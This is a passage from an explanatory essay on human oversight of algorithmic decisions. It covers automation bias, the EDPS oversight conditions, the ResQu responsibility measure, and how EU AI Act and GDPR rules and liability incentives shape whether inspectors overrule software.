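In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. He argues that people generally cannot provide the supervision these policies expect. He also argues that promising supervision makes it easier to adopt a faulty or controversial tool, because agencies and vendors can say that a person makes the final decision.

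In one of Green's examples, the 2016 case of Eric Loomis, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, partly because they could weigh it against other information and disagree with it. In another, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifting suspect, and the police chief blamed poor investigative work. Human judgement thus helped both to justify the use of one tool and to explain the failure of another.

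Defenders of oversight reply that agencies may use these tools anyway, and that a person who catches some errors is better than nobody. The child-welfare workers described earlier did catch a fault in their software. But having a person review the output helps only if they correct more errors than they create, and the bail judges mostly did not.

Green doubts that better training or explanations would solve the problem. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt one. The public would then review the plan and decide whether to approve it before the agency could go ahead. Such reviews take time and could still approve a bad tool, but they would put the burden of proof on the organisation that chooses the tool instead of on the employee who uses it.

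### Conditions for effective oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, sees more value in human oversight. But in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it warns against using oversight to excuse a defective system. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues:

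- the person has the means to intervene and override the system
- the person has the information needed to judge its decisions
- the person is free to override it when appropriate
- the person's intentions fit the role, which means trying to prevent harm and treat people fairly

Poland's job centres did not meet the third condition. From 2014 to 2019, they used software that sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much help each would get. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

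The EDPS uses Australia's Robodebt scheme to illustrate the fourth condition. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets for the number issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and understanding to stop wrong notices, but the targets gave them a reason not to.

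An experiment by the European Commission's research centre suggests that this isn't limited to government agencies. In it, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Those who received recommendations were no more likely to follow them when the software was designed to be fair than when it was not. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee good oversight. The students in the simulated flights had reliable gauges and were free to ignore the computer, but they still missed many of its errors.

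The EDPS recommends regular outside audits, including checks on how often people follow the system. One audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean that officers weren't thinking for themselves, or that they considered each case carefully and usually agreed.

### Measuring the person's share

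Douer and Meyer propose a more precise measure in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). It gives the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's information is known:

responsibility = H(outcome | machine's information) ÷ H(outcome)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a decision with two possible outcomes, one of which has probability p, it is

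H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if the outcome is certain and 1 if both outcomes are equally likely. The numerator is the average uncertainty left once you know the machine's information.

Suppose a machine rejects 10 of every 100 items and an inspector makes the final decision. If the inspector always agrees with the machine, the uncertainty about whether any one item is rejected is 0.469 bits. Knowing the machine's verdict removes all of that uncertainty, so the inspector's responsibility is 0 ÷ 0.469 = 0, even though the inspector approved every decision.

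The table compares this inspector with three others, using invented figures and treating the machine's verdict as all the information it provides.

| What the inspector does | Agreement with the machine | Uncertainty about the outcome | Uncertainty left after the machine's verdict | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 0.469 | 0 | 0% |
| Cancels half the alarms and adds none | 95% | 0.286 | 0.100 | 35% |
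| Reverses 5% of alarms and 5% of passes | 95% | 0.584 | 0.286 | 49% |
| Rejects 10% of items, with no relation to the machine's verdicts | 82% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 100% |

The second and third inspectors both agree with the machine 95% of the time but have different shares of responsibility. An agreement rate like VioGén's therefore can't show how much a person contributes, even if 95% sounds close to automatic approval.

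The measure is also limited because it describes influence on the outcome, so an inspector who cancelled half the alarms by tossing a coin would score the same 35% as one who studied each item. An inspector who always did the opposite of the machine would score zero, as would one who examined every item carefully and happened to agree with the machine each time.

The score is also an average over many cases, and it is valid only if the person and the machine keep behaving in the same way. It can show that an inspector usually has little influence, but not who was responsible for a particular missed crack.

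If a machine is much more accurate than the inspector, an inspector who wants to make as few errors as possible will seldom overrule it, and so will score close to zero for responsibility. An employer may then have to choose between getting the most accurate decisions and having a person who bears a substantial share of responsibility for them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the maker of a high-risk system (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI used for listed purposes such as education, credit scoring and public services. Software that checks lenses for scratches would probably not count as high-risk.

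These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), the system must also enable those people to remain aware of possible automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a psychological bias explicitly. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

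Laux and Ruschemeier object that this division does not match the causes of the problem. The provider controls the display and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and the working environment. A provider could claim to have done its duty by including a warning about automation bias, even if the deployer gives its inspectors ten seconds per image.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading of Article 14. Because it requires oversight to be effective, they think providers should have to show that their measures work. They also think deployers should have to address the causes of automation bias that are within their control. No court has to accept this reading. If one did, the earlier experiments give reason to doubt that warnings alone would be enough.

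The duty would also be hard to enforce. One wrong decision can't prove automation bias, because the inspector might have made the same mistake alone. Proving it usually takes evidence from many decisions or an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine records of how the inspector worked. If an inspector approved hundreds of alarms in two seconds each, the time stamps would be useful evidence.

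Experts must also know what the right decision would have been, which is harder when the issue is fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose maker considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails this test, but a reviewer might still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the maker's rule.

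Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. A provider could try to comply by making inspectors doubt the software more, which would have made matters worse for the Siemens workers who saw only a score. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the standards cover both mistakes.

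A system for one of the listed purposes may also be exempt from the high-risk duties if it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies before selling the system. Software that gives its advice after the inspector's first verdict might formally qualify, although its purpose may be to change that verdict.

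### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are needed for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

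The article therefore does not apply to a cracked bearing, but it could apply to a benefit claim or a job application. Michigan's welfare-fraud system, MiDAS, would be an obvious case if it operated in Europe, because it could issue findings of fraud without anyone looking at them. *Computer Says No!* (Elyounes, 2021) uses MiDAS and other welfare-fraud systems to study officials' discretion.

An employer does not necessarily avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and gives lenders the result as a score. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively when deciding whether to grant a loan. This can be true even if an employee of the lender has the power to decide differently.

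A system designed to advise inspectors can therefore count as an automated one in law, much as it can become one in practice when inspectors stop checking its advice. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR. Training an official to resist automation bias doesn't change this if the official's decisions still depend on the score.

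It may be hard to prove how much someone relied on a score. Douer and Meyer's measure could help, since a result near zero would suggest that the score determined nearly every decision. But the result could also be near zero if officials had examined the files independently and reached the same conclusions.

### Jurors, radiologists and manufacturers

Doctors have to consider how a jury might judge their use of AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked American adults to judge an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often when AI had flagged the abnormality than when AI had also missed it or the radiologist had worked without AI. Telling participants the AI's error rate tended to make them more lenient toward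 the radiologist.

A radiologist who dismisses a correct alarm may therefore face more blame than one who never had the software, although both missed the same disease. Jurors hear about the alarm that proved right, but probably not about the many false ones the radiologist correctly dismissed. The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury, so the experiment shows a likely bias in people's judgements but does not show how real trials would end.

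If the machine makes the diagnosis alone, its maker may accept the liability. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening software IDx-DR, says it takes responsibility for the software's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed. The American Medical Association holds that makers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses. A clinic would still be responsible for its own mistakes, such as failing to tell a patient about a positive result. The maker's promise covers only the disease the software screens for, so a patient with undetected glaucoma would have no claim under it.

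Makers of advisory software can more easily argue that the doctor made the diagnosis. From 9 December 2026, updated EU product liability rules will explicitly cover software, and injured people will not have to prove that the maker was careless. But they will still have to show that the software was defective, and one miss may not be enough if the software has a published error rate.

Liability gives the maker a reason to test its software carefully, but also to set a low threshold for referral. If the maker pays for misses while clinics and patients pay for false alarms, it will prefer software that refers too many people. A contract that makes the maker share the cost of unnecessary referrals would reduce this problem.

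### Reasons to agree or overrule

These rules affect how inspectors respond to an alarm. Suppose that accepting a false alarm causes the inspector a units of trouble and dismissing a correct one causes b units. If the inspector cares only about avoiding trouble, they will accept an alarm when they think its chance of being right is above

a ÷ (a + b)

A radiologist who fears a lawsuit might consider dismissing a correct alarm 50 times as bad as recalling a patient unnecessarily. They would then accept any alarm with more than about a 2% chance of being right. If the hospital thinks dismissing a correct alarm is only 10 times as harmful as an unnecessary recall, it would want the radiologist to accept only alarms with more than about a 9% chance. The radiologist will therefore recall more healthy patients than the hospital wants, although each recall makes sense for the radiologist.

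Airport screeners may have the opposite incentive. An unnecessary search delays the queue immediately, but nobody may ever discover a missed knife. Unless covert tests or inserted images reveal misses, screeners have more reason to dismiss alarms than the airport wants.

The EDPS adds that some people won't overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Agreeing is safer for them because they can put part of the blame for an error on the software. They may also get little credit for overruling it correctly, since a prevented disaster usually goes unnoticed.

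In a human-only design, inspectors can't excuse an error by saying they agreed with the machine, because there is no machine verdict. They also can't do so when they and the machine give independent verdicts and a tie-breaker settles disagreements. If inspectors record a first verdict before seeing the machine's, the record protects those who looked carefully, but it also shows when they saw a correct alarm and didn't change their minds.

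The supervisor of an automated line has a different reason not to intervene. Stopping the line reduces output immediately, while letting it run seems like normal work even if defects are getting through. In a divided design, the inspectors have little reason to worry about cases they never see. The manager who sets the cut-off benefits from the saved labour immediately and may have left before the misses are discovered.

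Employers can correct some of these incentives by planting cases with known answers, so they can credit inspectors for correctly overruling the machine.
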